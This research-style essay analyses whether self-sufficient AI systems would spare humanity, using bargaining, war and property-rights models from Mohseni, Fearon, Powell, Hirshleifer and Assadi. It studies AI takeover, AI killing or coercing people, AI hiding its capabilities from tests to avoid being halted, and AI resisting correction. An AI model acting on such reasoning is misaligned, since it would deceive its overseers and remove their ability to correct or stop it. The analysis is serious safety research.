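Shipments of humanoid robots have risen quickly. Chinese firms shipped 14,400 in 2025, about 80% of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies about 18,000 worldwide. The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000 in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026). Counterpoint Research, another firm, counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

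If production started at 60,000 humanoids a year and doubled annually, manufacturers would have made 100 million by about 2036, or by about 2033 if it tripled annually. Both dates fit Cotra's forecast better than Lee's, but they depend on growth continuing for years and on no robots wearing out.

Evidence on usefulness and durability is more favourable to Lee. Vedomosti reports that shops, theme parks and public transport are driving the growth, while use in factories and warehouses still consists mainly of trials. A robot that greets theme park visitors does not replace a miner or a chip engineer. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026) reports that Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot but is keeping this year's units for its own testing, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, calls reliability a central obstacle. The article also describes a more encouraging case, in which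 a robot from the company Figure worked at a BMW plant for eleven months and took part in more than 30,000 production cycles.

AI software has advanced faster than Cotra expected. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) recounts that by March 2026, AI was already starting to meet the predictions she had made in January. She had forecast that by the end of the year the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would be 169, and *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 174 in November. This matters most if Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good brains. It would change Lee's view less, since he already thought AI might have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years and still lack the bodies.

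### Why income is a poor guide to dependence

Suppose people earn 1 per cent of world income, and 3,000 of them can make chip-plant repairs that no machine can. If those 3,000 died, chip production would stop, and the AI population would shrink as its existing chips failed. Now suppose instead that people earn 30 per cent of world income as therapists, waiters and musicians for one another, while machines run every mine, chip plant and power station. If everyone in that economy died, the AI systems would lose nothing they use. Although people earn a much larger share of income in the second economy, only in the first does the AI systems' need for human work give people any protection.

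Irreplaceable work can be badly paid because a wage reflects what one more worker adds. If 30,000 people can make the repairs and the plants need only 3,000, an employer can easily replace any one worker, but not all of them.

Economists have studied the same problem for industries. Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that, in a competitive economy, a small disruption to an industry reduces total output by the industry's sales as a share of GDP times the percentage loss in its efficiency. Large disruptions can do much more damage than this rule predicts. Oil sales rose from 2 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 per cent in 1980 after a series of supply shocks, so a further shock in 1980 would have done almost four times as much harm as one of the same size in 1972.

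The death of every worker would be a much larger shock. To see how badly the labour share could understate it, suppose that output is

Y = 1 / (0.01/L + 0.99/M),

where L is human work and M is machine work, and both equal 1 today. These invented numbers give labour a 1 per cent share of income.

| Human work lost | Fall in output that the labour share predicts | Actual fall in output |
|---|---|---|
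| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 50% |
| 100% | 1% | 100% |

The table assumes that machines can never fully replace people. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. In his model, AI eventually does all such work, and output becomes the sum of what machines and people each contribute. Losing every worker would then reduce output only by the amount people had contributed. Today, he writes, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working. But his possible bottlenecks include feeding and sheltering people, which an AI population living alone would not need to do. AI could therefore become self-sufficient before it had automated everything a human economy needs.

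*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that the conclusion changes if some essential physical task cannot be automated, because people then remain necessary even with unlimited compute. The paper comes close to formalizing Lee's position, but it assumes that such a task exists, and Cotra and Lee disagree about that.

A more direct measure is how much AI production would fall if people disappeared. A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, uses this idea to define three milestones for any sector. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep producing without people, and output falls drastically. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if people left, because they contribute less than it takes to deal with them or feed them. Farming has not reached adequacy, since tractors produce nothing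 without farmers.

Adequacy across the whole chain that makes and powers AI systems is roughly the point where AI could survive human extinction. AI systems would still lose a great deal by killing everyone at that stage. That loss would keep shrinking until supremacy, when killing people would no longer deprive AI systems of anything they needed. Giving a single date for self-sufficiency obscures this decline, which also matters for bargaining and for models of how human and AI populations change.

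### The limits of being needed

AI may need only a small part of humanity. If it needed 50 million people, about 0.6 per cent of the population, it would also have to keep alive the farmers, doctors and others who support them. But it might have no practical use for billions of other people. AI's dependence on some people could therefore prevent extinction without preventing mass death.

The number of people AI needs could also fall a long way before reaching zero. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled workers who wear head cameras and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee thinks an AI society would need far more people than that, because the jobs are so spread out. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. But he expects AI could run a society through willing human workers a decade or more before robots can do everything people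 do.

Cotra argues that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. AI Impacts points out that an AI trying to enslave or persuade the people it needs would have to get all of them to cooperate, across many countries. That obstacle is much smaller when the AI needs a thousand people than when it needs tens of millions. The AI could also make those workers build the robots that would replace them.

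An AI might also be wrong about whether it can manage without people. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do occasional tasks, and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace. An overconfident AI could kill everyone during this period and then break down a few years later. AI Impacts concedes that its argument doesn't apply to a system without long-term goals, although such a system would have less reason to seek power.

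AI's need for human workers, such as electricians, also does not protect against people who use an obedient AI to build a weapon, because that need does not affect their decision.

Finally, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while they still depend on people for key physical tasks. She therefore argues against waiting for clear evidence that AI is self-sufficient before adopting alignment and control measures. After such a takeover, people would survive for as long as the AI systems needed their work, but they would have little power to stop those systems from building their replacements.

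## Bargaining and conflict between unequal parties

When AI systems need human work, people can ask for something in return. How much they get depends on their leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm it. People who own very little can still have a lot of leverage, as the 3,000 chip-plant repairers would if they acted together.

### What each side gets if bargaining fails

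Economists predict the result of a bargain from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Suppose a village produces 30 units of food a year on its own. A landowner arrives upstream, and together they could produce 100 units. If talks fail, the landowner will divert the river, leaving the landowner with 60 units and the village with 10. They would therefore produce 30 more units in total by agreeing. If they split that gain equally, the landowner gets 75 units and the village gets 25.

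Both sides prefer this deal to no deal, and nobody has used force. But the village is 5 units worse off than before the landowner came. It could do even worse if the landowner were more patient or better at sticking to a demand. A landowner who captured nine tenths of the gain would leave the village with 13 units.

Mohseni applies this reasoning to people and AI. A bargain guarantees people only what they would get if talks failed, and that may be less than they had before AI. Bargaining theory therefore gives only weak support to the common hope that people and AI will stay useful to each other and that the relationship will stay good for both as a result.

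### Mohseni's model

The model has one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest, so x is the human share of power measured in resources. People's payoff is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−gx),

where g is the productivity of resources in human hands. The payoff rises with x, but each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before. Before AI, people held everything and g was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises g. People then reach their old payoff when gx = 1, so the share that restores pre-AI welfare is x_h = 1/g.

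The AI produces κ(1 − x) units of whatever its goals require, where κ is its capability. It reaches this level only if people get at least a share x̄, the amount that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Below x̄, its output drops to a fraction θ of that level. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. At θ = 0 the AI can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it is self-sufficient. If bargaining failed, people could do damage γ to the AI, measured as a fraction of the most it could produce.

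Now consider an AI that cares nothing for people. If it makes a deal, it gets κ(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it gets κ(θ − γ). It therefore gains from any deal that gives people at least x̄ but less than 1 − θ + γ. People need more than x_h to be better off than before AI, so a deal that suits both is possible if

max(x̄, x_h) < 1 − θ + γ.

Once the AI is fully independent, x̄ no longer matters and the condition becomes x_h < γ. The AI's capability appears in neither condition, because it raises the AI's output by the same proportion with a deal and without one. The conditions depend instead on the share of that output the AI would lose without people or through their resistance.

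### A worked example

Suppose AI makes resources 20 times as productive when people use them, so people need 5 per cent of the total to live as well as before (x_h = 0.05). Suppose also that human labour needs 3 per cent of the total to continue (x̄ = 0.03).

| Independence θ | Damage people can do γ | Limit on what the AI would give | Is that above the 5% people need? | People's payoff at the limit (pre-AI = 100%) |
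|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10% | Yes | 137% |
| 0.97 | 0 | 3% | No | 71% |
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 7% | Yes | 119% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% | No | 87% |

At θ = 0.90, the AI alone would produce 90 per cent of what it produces with human help. It therefore gains from exchange if it gives people anything up to 10 per cent of resources, and they need only 5 per cent to restore their old welfare. At θ = 0.97, the AI would give at most 3 per cent, which is too little to restore it.

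For a while, the ability to do damage can still secure people the share they need. If they could destroy 4 per cent of the AI's potential output, failed talks would leave it with 93 per cent, so it would give up to 7 per cent to avoid this. Mohseni doesn't count this relationship as mutually beneficial, since the AI would have 97 per cent if people did not exist and at most 95 per cent after giving them what they need. At θ = 1 people have only the threat, which would get them at most 4 per cent when they need 5.

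A threat of fixed size also weakens as the AI becomes able to produce more. If people can destroy 4 units when the AI can produce 100, γ is 0.04. If the AI can later produce 1,000 units and people can still destroy only 4, γ falls to 0.004.

The table shows the most the AI would pay, and an AI with strong bargaining power would pay much less. In the first row, such an AI might offer only the 3 per cent that keeps people working, unless they could do better by refusing. Their payoff would then be 71 per cent of its old level, even though the AI could afford to pay them three times as much. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that suited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of the combinations, but bargaining led to a deal in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

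The threshold x_h concerns welfare, not survival. In both rows where exchange fails, the limit would still leave people with most of their old payoff. The subsistence share is roughly 5 per cent of output today, so it would be about 0.25 per cent if resources were 20 times as productive. The 4 per cent limit in the last row is 16 times that share.

People fare much worse if they can neither help the AI nor hurt it. An AI that doesn't care about them gains nothing by giving them resources, so they keep only what they would have after failed talks. Mohseni assumes that this amount falls as AI becomes more capable but does not derive by how much. On the same rough figures, mass starvation would begin if failed talks made people lose about 92 per cent of their pre-AI payoff, and extinction would require a far greater loss.

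### Who holds the leverage

Humans bargain as separate groups rather than as one party. If several groups can supply what an AI needs, it can play them off against each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. In Mohseni's model, this happens no matter how much the AI depends on what they supply. A group has leverage when the AI cannot replace it, as with a cartel of chip makers or a union of everyone who can run the plants.

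Mohseni also solves an example in which 5 per cent of people control the computing that AI depends on. This elite remains better off than before without any goodwill from the AI until θ reaches 0.92. The other 95 per cent already need a great deal of goodwill to remain better off at θ = 0.5. Much of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the majority bargains less well and would suffer more from conflict. If the majority matched the elite on both, it would need no goodwill at θ = 0.5 either.

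An elite's leverage could be enough to prevent extinction, since an elite of 5 per cent of today's population would be about 410 million people. An average human share would not show how differently the elite and the majority fared.

Competition among AI systems for human help can raise what people are paid, up to the help's full value to those systems. But that value is only 1 − θ, and it disappears as AI becomes independent. Smith's case for well-paid human work relies on comparative advantage, which has the same limit. Comparative advantage can explain why people add something to production, but they also have to add more than they need to receive.

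### Alignment in place of leverage

Once leverage is gone, people can keep their old welfare only if the AI values it. Mohseni gives the AI a degree of alignment α between 0 and 1. Its payoff is then

(1 − α) × (its own goal output) + α × (the human payoff).

Consider a fully independent AI with nearly all the bargaining power. If it gives people a little more, it loses κ units of goal output for each unit of resources, which it weights by 1 − α. People gain u′(x), the slope of their payoff, which it weights by α. It keeps giving for as long as the second amount is larger. To bring people past x_h, it must still want to give when they reach that point:

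α × u′(x_h) > (1 − α) × κ.

Rearranging this gives the alignment required:

α* = κ / (κ + u′(x_h)).

With g = 20, the slope at x_h is 20/e, or about 7.4.

| AI capability κ | Alignment required α* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 |

The requirement approaches 1 because a more capable AI gives up more for each unit it leaves to people, while the unit is still worth the same to them. This happens even when the AI doesn't have all the bargaining power. Mohseni proves a lower bound that holds for any split of that power, and in this example the bound is already 0.988 at κ = 1,000. The individual numbers mean little, since α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs, but the requirement approaches 1 for any fixed choice of units.

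That approach depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals: as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people get from it. Almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, which supports part of the premise, but the premise also assumes that this benefit keeps growing with capability. An AI that wanted to finish a fixed set of calculations would have no use for more resources after a certain point, and moderate alignment could be enough. In the part of Mohseni's simulations where people were weakest, the median alignment required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

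The requirement, α*, also stops rising if AI makes people's resources more productive as fast as it becomes more capable. It is 0.93 with κ = 100 and g = 20, and still 0.93 with κ = 10,000 and g = 2,000. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point.

The degree of alignment needed for human survival depends heavily on how the human payoff varies with resources. In Mohseni's formula, the first scrap of resources is worth only e (about 2.7) times as much per unit as resources at x_h, but a starving person values food far more than that. If the human payoff were instead the logarithm of x, a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power would give people a share α/((1 − α)κ) whenever α was above zero. At κ = 1,000 and α = 0.01, that is 0.001 per cent of resources. On the earlier subsistence figure, this would keep about 33 million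 people alive, so humanity would survive even though most people would die. Even with this more favourable payoff, an AI with insatiable goals and a fixed, small concern for people would support fewer of them as it became more capable. A further thousandfold rise in capability would reduce the number to about 33,000.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

The discussion so far compares fixed balances of power. A change in the balance creates a separate danger, which political scientists have studied in relations between states.

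War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so some deal would leave both better off than fighting. The commitment problem is one explanation of why even sides that calculate well may not reach such a deal. A side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it still can. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this can happen even when both sides agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining side fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

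Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because they expected Russian power to keep growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise.

Powell (2006) works out in *War as a Commitment Problem* how large a shift in power must be to cause war. Suppose people and an AI divide a fixed annual output. War would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the rest. The AI's probability of winning a war is 0.3 today but will rise to 0.6 next year and stay there.

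- If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of the original output each year.
- If they wait, the AI can demand what it would expect from a war, 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent, which leaves people with 52 per cent.

People who care enough about the future would fight. But if the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, waiting would leave them with 60 per cent of output, and they would keep the peace. Very patient sides fight when the rise exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of output that war destroys. In this example, that threshold is 25 percentage points. If war would destroy at least half of output, no shift is large enough to make them fight.

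The speed of the transition also matters, because the AI can compensate people in advance only while it is still weak. In a slow transition, it could give them most of the output for many years, and they might accept a smaller share afterwards. In a sudden transition, it would have almost no time to do this.

A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In Powell's version, again with a fifth of output at stake, peace breaks down if a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it is attacked. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone has caused many wars. Leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

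Secrecy also makes a deal harder to reach. Before the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia, Japanese leaders knew much more than the Russians about how well Japan's army could fight. The Russians would not have believed a simple announcement, and explaining Japan's plans would have spoiled them. An AI might be in a similar position. Mohseni models people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are fairly rare, and hiding takes little effort and usually works, every highly capable AI hides its capability, including the aligned ones. People would then learn too little from their tests to know when to act.

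Mohseni also models the decision to halt. After people and an AI make a first deal, people can either freeze the relationship or let the AI become stronger. In one example, when the AI has no alignment, people freeze the relationship in 65 per cent of the cases examined, even though both sides would have preferred some deal in which the AI carried on. When alignment (α) is 0.8, the figure rises to 86 per cent, because a moderately aligned AI offers such a good first deal that people have more to lose by continuing. It falls to 43 per cent at α = 0.99 and reaches zero just above 0.995.

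Freezing kills no one in this model because the AI cannot resist, but a real AI might. The risk of extinction could therefore be highest while people are losing power quickly but can still fight, rather than when their share of power is lowest. The chance of extinction through such a war is the chance of war, times the chance that the AI wins, times the chance that it then kills everyone. With invented figures of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 for the middle of the transition, the result is 4 per cent. Later, when people may be too weak to try fighting, invented figures of 0.01, 1 and 0.2 give 0.2 per cent, though a powerless humanity could still die in other ways. Fearon's and Powell's work is mainly about the chance of war, and we cannot use it to predict whether a victorious AI would leave anyone alive.

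Humans could also lose their power without a war. Two sides sometimes bargain over something that is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Each concession then weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. According to Powell, Fearon later showed that if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the declining side never fights, because it always finds the next concession no worse than war. People who hand over power grids, armies and courts to AI bit by bit might never reach a point where resistance seems worthwhile. War does break out if a single concession shifts the balance far enough, and the threshold is again 25 percentage points if fighting would destroy a fifth of output. Giving AI control of a country's armed forces could be a concession that large.

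Both sides can help reduce the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. Mohseni recommends that people build devices to bind AI to future terms while humans can still halt the transition, because they would have to negotiate any later device from a position of weakness.

The same problem arises between human states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this competition creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Such a war would raise the risk of extinction while people still held nearly all the power.

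### What the weaker side keeps

If a fight does start, the weaker side's prospects depend on how decisive fighting is. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two formulas. The first depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. If people supply a fraction s of all the effort in the conflict, their success is

p = s^m / (s^m + (1 − s)^m).

Here p can be either the chance of winning everything or the fraction of the prize that people keep. The exponent m is the decisiveness of conflict, a term from Hirshleifer's *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). When m is large, a small advantage in force brings a large advantage in results.

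| Human share of effort | Success if m = 0.5 | Success if m = 1 | Success if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 45% | 40% | 23% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.0001% |

This formula comes closer than anything else in bargaining theory to giving a threshold in the human share of power, measured as fighting effort. When m is 1, a side's chance of winning falls in proportion to its share of the effort, so there is no threshold. When m is 3, the chance falls steeply, but most of the fall happens not far below equality. A side with 40 per cent of the effort has less than half the chance of winning it would have at equality. If conflict with AI is decisive, then, people would lose most of their chance of winning long before their share became tiny, though they could lose without dying out.

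In the ratio formula, a side that makes no effort loses everything. Hirshleifer thinks this fits battles on open ground with full information and weapons that never tire. In other conditions a victor gets distracted or exhausted, lacks information, and finds it expensive to track down every last thing of value, while the losers have places to hide. For such cases he proposes a formula that depends on the difference between the efforts F₁ and F₂:

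p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁))),

where k plays the part that m plays in the ratio formula. A side that gives up without a fight still keeps something. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends about 66 on fighting and the second spends nothing, yet the second keeps 6.7 per cent of the prize.

*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that fighting badly, or at high cost, has the same effect in this model as wanting the prize less. Humanity can therefore be described as the side that values the prize less, even if people care about survival above all else, and they could still do best by submitting. Submission is one of four possible outcomes Ewerhart finds, along with peace, war and insurgency. In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps a fixed force in the field, while the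 weaker side usually lies low or attacks without warning, so that the stronger side cannot predict which.

The side that submits could keep less than 6.7 per cent. If the stronger side valued the prize at 40,000 instead of 400, it would spend about 184 on fighting, and the side that submitted would keep 0.06 per cent. The more an AI valued the resources people held, the more thoroughly it would search for them. Better sensors and tireless robots would also remove some of the imperfections that let losers keep anything.

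*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) gives two conditions for rivals to go on coexisting without a ruler above them. Extra fighting effort must bring strongly diminishing returns, and each side's income must stay above the minimum it needs to remain viable. For people, that minimum is the subsistence share. If they need 5 per cent of output to keep everyone fed and contribute a tenth of the fighting effort, they keep enough when the decisiveness parameter m is 1 and far too little when it is 3. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) gets the opposite result from a model in which each side consists of individuals who would rather leave the fighting to others. Coexistence there can last even when conflict is decisive and individuals need high incomes. Many AI systems working for one goal might not leave the fighting to each other in this way.

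Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) argues that weakness can even help. A poorer side has less to lose by neglecting production, so it puts more of its resources into fighting and often narrows the gap with a richer rival. The gap widens only when conflict is decisive enough. This is somewhat reassuring if people's share of resources has fallen to a third, but much less so if it has fallen to a millionth, because a side cannot put more into fighting than it has.

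*Fighting Against the Odds* (Mehlum and Moene, 2006) shows that even a very unequal fight can be long and severe when the winner gains a lasting advantage, such as control of the army and police, because victory today may then secure victory for good. A contest over who controls AI could well give the winner such an advantage.

### Trade, threats and being left alone

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in work that Mohseni summarises, argues that failures of information and commitment are unusually likely between humans and AI, and that this makes war between them more likely. To reduce this risk, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property. People and AI systems could then trade repeatedly to mutual benefit, and each side would have something to lose by attacking.

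Salib and Goldstein leave out the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni's result explains why they have to. The value of trading with people is at most 1 − θ of the AI's output, so as θ approaches 1, that value disappears, along with the AI's reason to honour a trading relationship. Trade could still prevent conflict during the transition, when the commitment problem is worst.

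Barnett is more hopeful in a 2024 essay that Mohseni also discusses. He argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, because it doesn't have to force them to work and could satisfy those who want only a comfortable life with few resources. Mohseni agrees that if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, they are no worse off when bargaining fails, so they would be safe even without leverage. This is unlikely for an AI with insatiable goals, because people's land, energy and materials would be useful to it.

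Mohseni adds that people may want to keep the power to correct AI, and an AI with its own goals has a reason to resist correction. Even an AI with bounded goals must therefore care about people to some degree before it will accept their oversight. It must care more if the oversight is more effective, because it stands to lose more by accepting it.

A little leverage could therefore be more dangerous than none. Powell describes a separate cause of war in which a state attacks because guarding against a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it. Suppose that protecting itself from human sabotage costs an AI 1 per cent of its output every year, and that killing everyone would cost 5 per cent once. After five years, protection would have cost as much as killing everyone, and five years is a short time for an AI that plans a thousand years ahead. The survey *Economics of Conflict*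 likewise lists longer time horizons among the things that can lead to conflict instead of settlement. If people could do no damage, the AI would not have this motive because it would have nothing to guard against.

Mohseni nevertheless recommends preserving people's ability to inflict losses on AI, since they have no other leverage once AI is independent. That advice is sound if the losses are large enough to secure a good deal, or if the AI would lose a lot by attacking people. In the last row of the worked example, people could destroy 4 per cent of the AI's output, which is too little to win back their old standard of living but might be enough to make the AI want to get rid of them.

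## Whether property rights protect owners with a small share

People who can neither trade with AI systems nor threaten them may still own things. If courts and police keep enforcing their claims, they could live on rents and dividends however small their share of the world's wealth became. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on this kind of legal protection. He compared living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner has few skills to sell, so low prices and protection from theft matter much more than the neighbours' values. Hanson argued that if the machines kept the peace with people under the same laws they used among themselves, even a modest income from property would buy a comfortable life in such a rich economy.

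Whether property rights protect people depends heavily on whether the same law covers people and AI systems, because a community can strictly respect its members' property and still rob outsiders. Hanson's argument explains why people should want a law that covers everyone, but AI systems would also need a reason to keep people under it after people had nothing left to offer.

### Why AI systems might protect useless owners

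Guive Assadi, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, tries to give that reason in *The case for AI property rights*. He proposes letting AI systems with lasting goals earn wages, own property and make contracts. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose similar rights but assume AI systems will want to buy human labour, whereas in Assadi's version people may do no work at all.

The argument starts from what property is for. Property coordinates activity, so someone who owns a house doesn't have to search for an empty one every night. It also rewards effort, since a restaurant owner who keeps the profits has a reason to clean the floors. Both benefits depend on owners expecting to keep what they have. If a powerful group takes everything from one set of owners, the others will wonder whether they are next. They will work and invest less, which will leave less for everyone to buy, including the group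 that took the property.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main thing stopping them is that taking everything Alaskans own would wreck trust in property everywhere. The gain would also be small, a one-time sum of about $3,000 for each of the other 340 million or so Americans.

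Suppose people live entirely on what they own, while three grades of AI do all the work. The weakest AI systems expect better models to replace them, after which they will live on their savings, as people do. If AI systems had by then established that anyone who isn't useful can lose everything, the retired systems would lose everything too. The weakest systems therefore have a reason to defend people's property now, and so does the middle grade, which also expects to become obsolete. This reason doesn't depend on AI systems liking, needing or fearing people. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might prefer working and buying paperclips to the risks of a revolt.

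Suppose humans own a share s of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, 1 − s. Suppose also that seizing human property would reduce the value of all wealth by a fraction λ because owners lost confidence. The AI systems' wealth would go from 1 − s to 1 − λ of the original total, so they would gain only if s were larger than λ. If λ were 5 per cent, they would gain by seizing a human share of 20 per cent but lose by seizing a share of 1 per cent. People would then be safer with a smaller share, provided λ stayed the same. Most of the objections to Assadi amount to the claim that λ would be close to zero if the victims were human.

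Assadi also expects property rights to encourage alignment. Developers would have to build AI systems that willingly hand over part of their wages, because they could not otherwise recover their training costs. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan points out that a developer who could do this could probably align AI in many other ways, so people would hardly need property rights to protect them. Assadi replies that the values of later generations of AI may drift, and that people will want a safeguard that still works if that happens.

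### What confiscation did to Russia

Assadi's main evidence that λ can be large is war communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized grain from peasants and banned most private trade during the Russian Civil War. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two thirds, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their population. Petrograd lost 70 per cent between 1918 and 1920, according to History Hit's *War Communism*.

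*Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) gives estimates for the territory that became the Soviet Union. In this table, 1913 is 100.

| Year | Large-scale industry | Agriculture | National income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 73 | 80 | 77 |
| 1918 | 31 | 61 | 47 |
| 1919 | 17 | 53 | 41 |
| 1920 | 17 | 50 | 41 |
| 1921 | 16 | 45 | 37 |
| 1922 | 22 | 54 | 43 |

Assadi's figure of 80 per cent is about right for large-scale industry, whose output fell by 84 per cent from 1913 to 1921 and by 78 per cent from 1917 to 1921. The output of small workshops fell much less, by a little over a third after 1917.

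It is harder to say how much of this was due to confiscation. The historian Siobhan Peeling warns in 1914-1918-online's *War Communism* (2014) that events under war communism did not necessarily happen because of it. The data are unreliable, and officials applied the policies unevenly. Other possible causes are the civil war and the 1918 peace with Germany, in which Russia lost territory with two fifths of its industrial resources. Harrison and Markevich nevertheless think that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause. Output fell fastest in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and the fall was concentrated in the sectors that the government nationalised early. Even in provinces without fighting, peasants sowed 12 per cent less land between 1917 and 1919, compared with a fifth less in provinces with fighting. The economy also failed to revive when the fighting stopped.

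So confiscation can do enormous damage, but most of this damage came from robbing people who produced things. Peasants had no reason to grow a surplus that the state would take for little or nothing. This loss of incentive doesn't depend on anyone fearing a precedent, and it wouldn't occur if the victims produced nothing, like the people in Assadi's future.

The seizure of the aristocracy's estates is a closer parallel. Peasant communities took most of that land, which won the Bolsheviks some loyalty from them. But the seizures spread beyond the aristocracy. The government nationalised the banks in January 1918 and large industry from that June, and by November 1920 it had extended public ownership to workshops with one or two workers. It also soon took grain from the peasants who had gained from the end of the estates. Assadi expects AI systems to fear this sequence.

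The recovery is less helpful to his case. The Bolsheviks abandoned war communism in 1921, and by 1925 most sectors had regained their 1913 output, according to 1914-1918-online's survey of the post-war economy. But Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, find that the new policy never fully made up the losses. Even so, the economy grew quickly though the government did not return the estates. A regime can apparently restore much of the confidence it needs among the remaining owners without giving anything back to its earlier victims.

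A patient AI might therefore accept a temporary collapse. Suppose seizing human property halved output for seven years, and output then recovered completely. The AI systems' gains would exceed their losses after 3.5/s years. That is 35 years if people had owned 10 per cent of everything, and 350 years if they had owned 1 per cent. Even the longer wait might be acceptable to a system that expects to last for thousands of years.

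### Filan's objections

Filan's biggest doubt is that people who produce nothing are easy to single out. AI systems could agree to deny property rights to owners who do nothing useful, and any system that still had work would be safe. Assadi answers that those systems will one day lose their work too. Filan replies that engineers might design AI so that old systems can be upgraded indefinitely. Assadi asks why people could not also be upgraded, and Filan thinks that would be harder because the brain did not evolve to be upgraded. But Filan finds it plausible that AI will keep improving for a long time after it has overtaken people, which is most of what Assadi's argument requires.

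The strongest AI systems might have no such fear. Filan imagines that they do 60 per cent of the work, weaker systems do 40 per cent and people do none. Assadi suggests that the weaker systems might strike or demand higher wages if they saw people lose everything. Filan notes that the strongest systems could then kill the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own data centres, and that simple jobs may always suit small, cheap models, so the victors would just have to build them again. The threat of a strike seems to protect people less than the fear of obsolescence does. It works only if the weaker systems see what happens to people as a sign of what will happen to them, and Filan objects that they might not.

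AI systems could settle that question by adopting a rule that protects every AI, however obsolete, and excludes only humans. Assadi says this division between humans and AI systems isn't inevitable. Most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and future alliances might mix people with AI systems or set some AI systems against others. He also argues that denying AI systems any rights would sharpen the division by giving them a shared grievance, as slavery did to slaves.

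These are reasons to doubt that AI systems will unite against people, but they don't show that a rule protecting only AI systems' property would be unstable once it existed. The line between humans and AI is unusually clear, and an AI won't become human with age the way young people become old. An AI might still worry that a coalition willing to change the rules once could change them again, as the Bolsheviks did.

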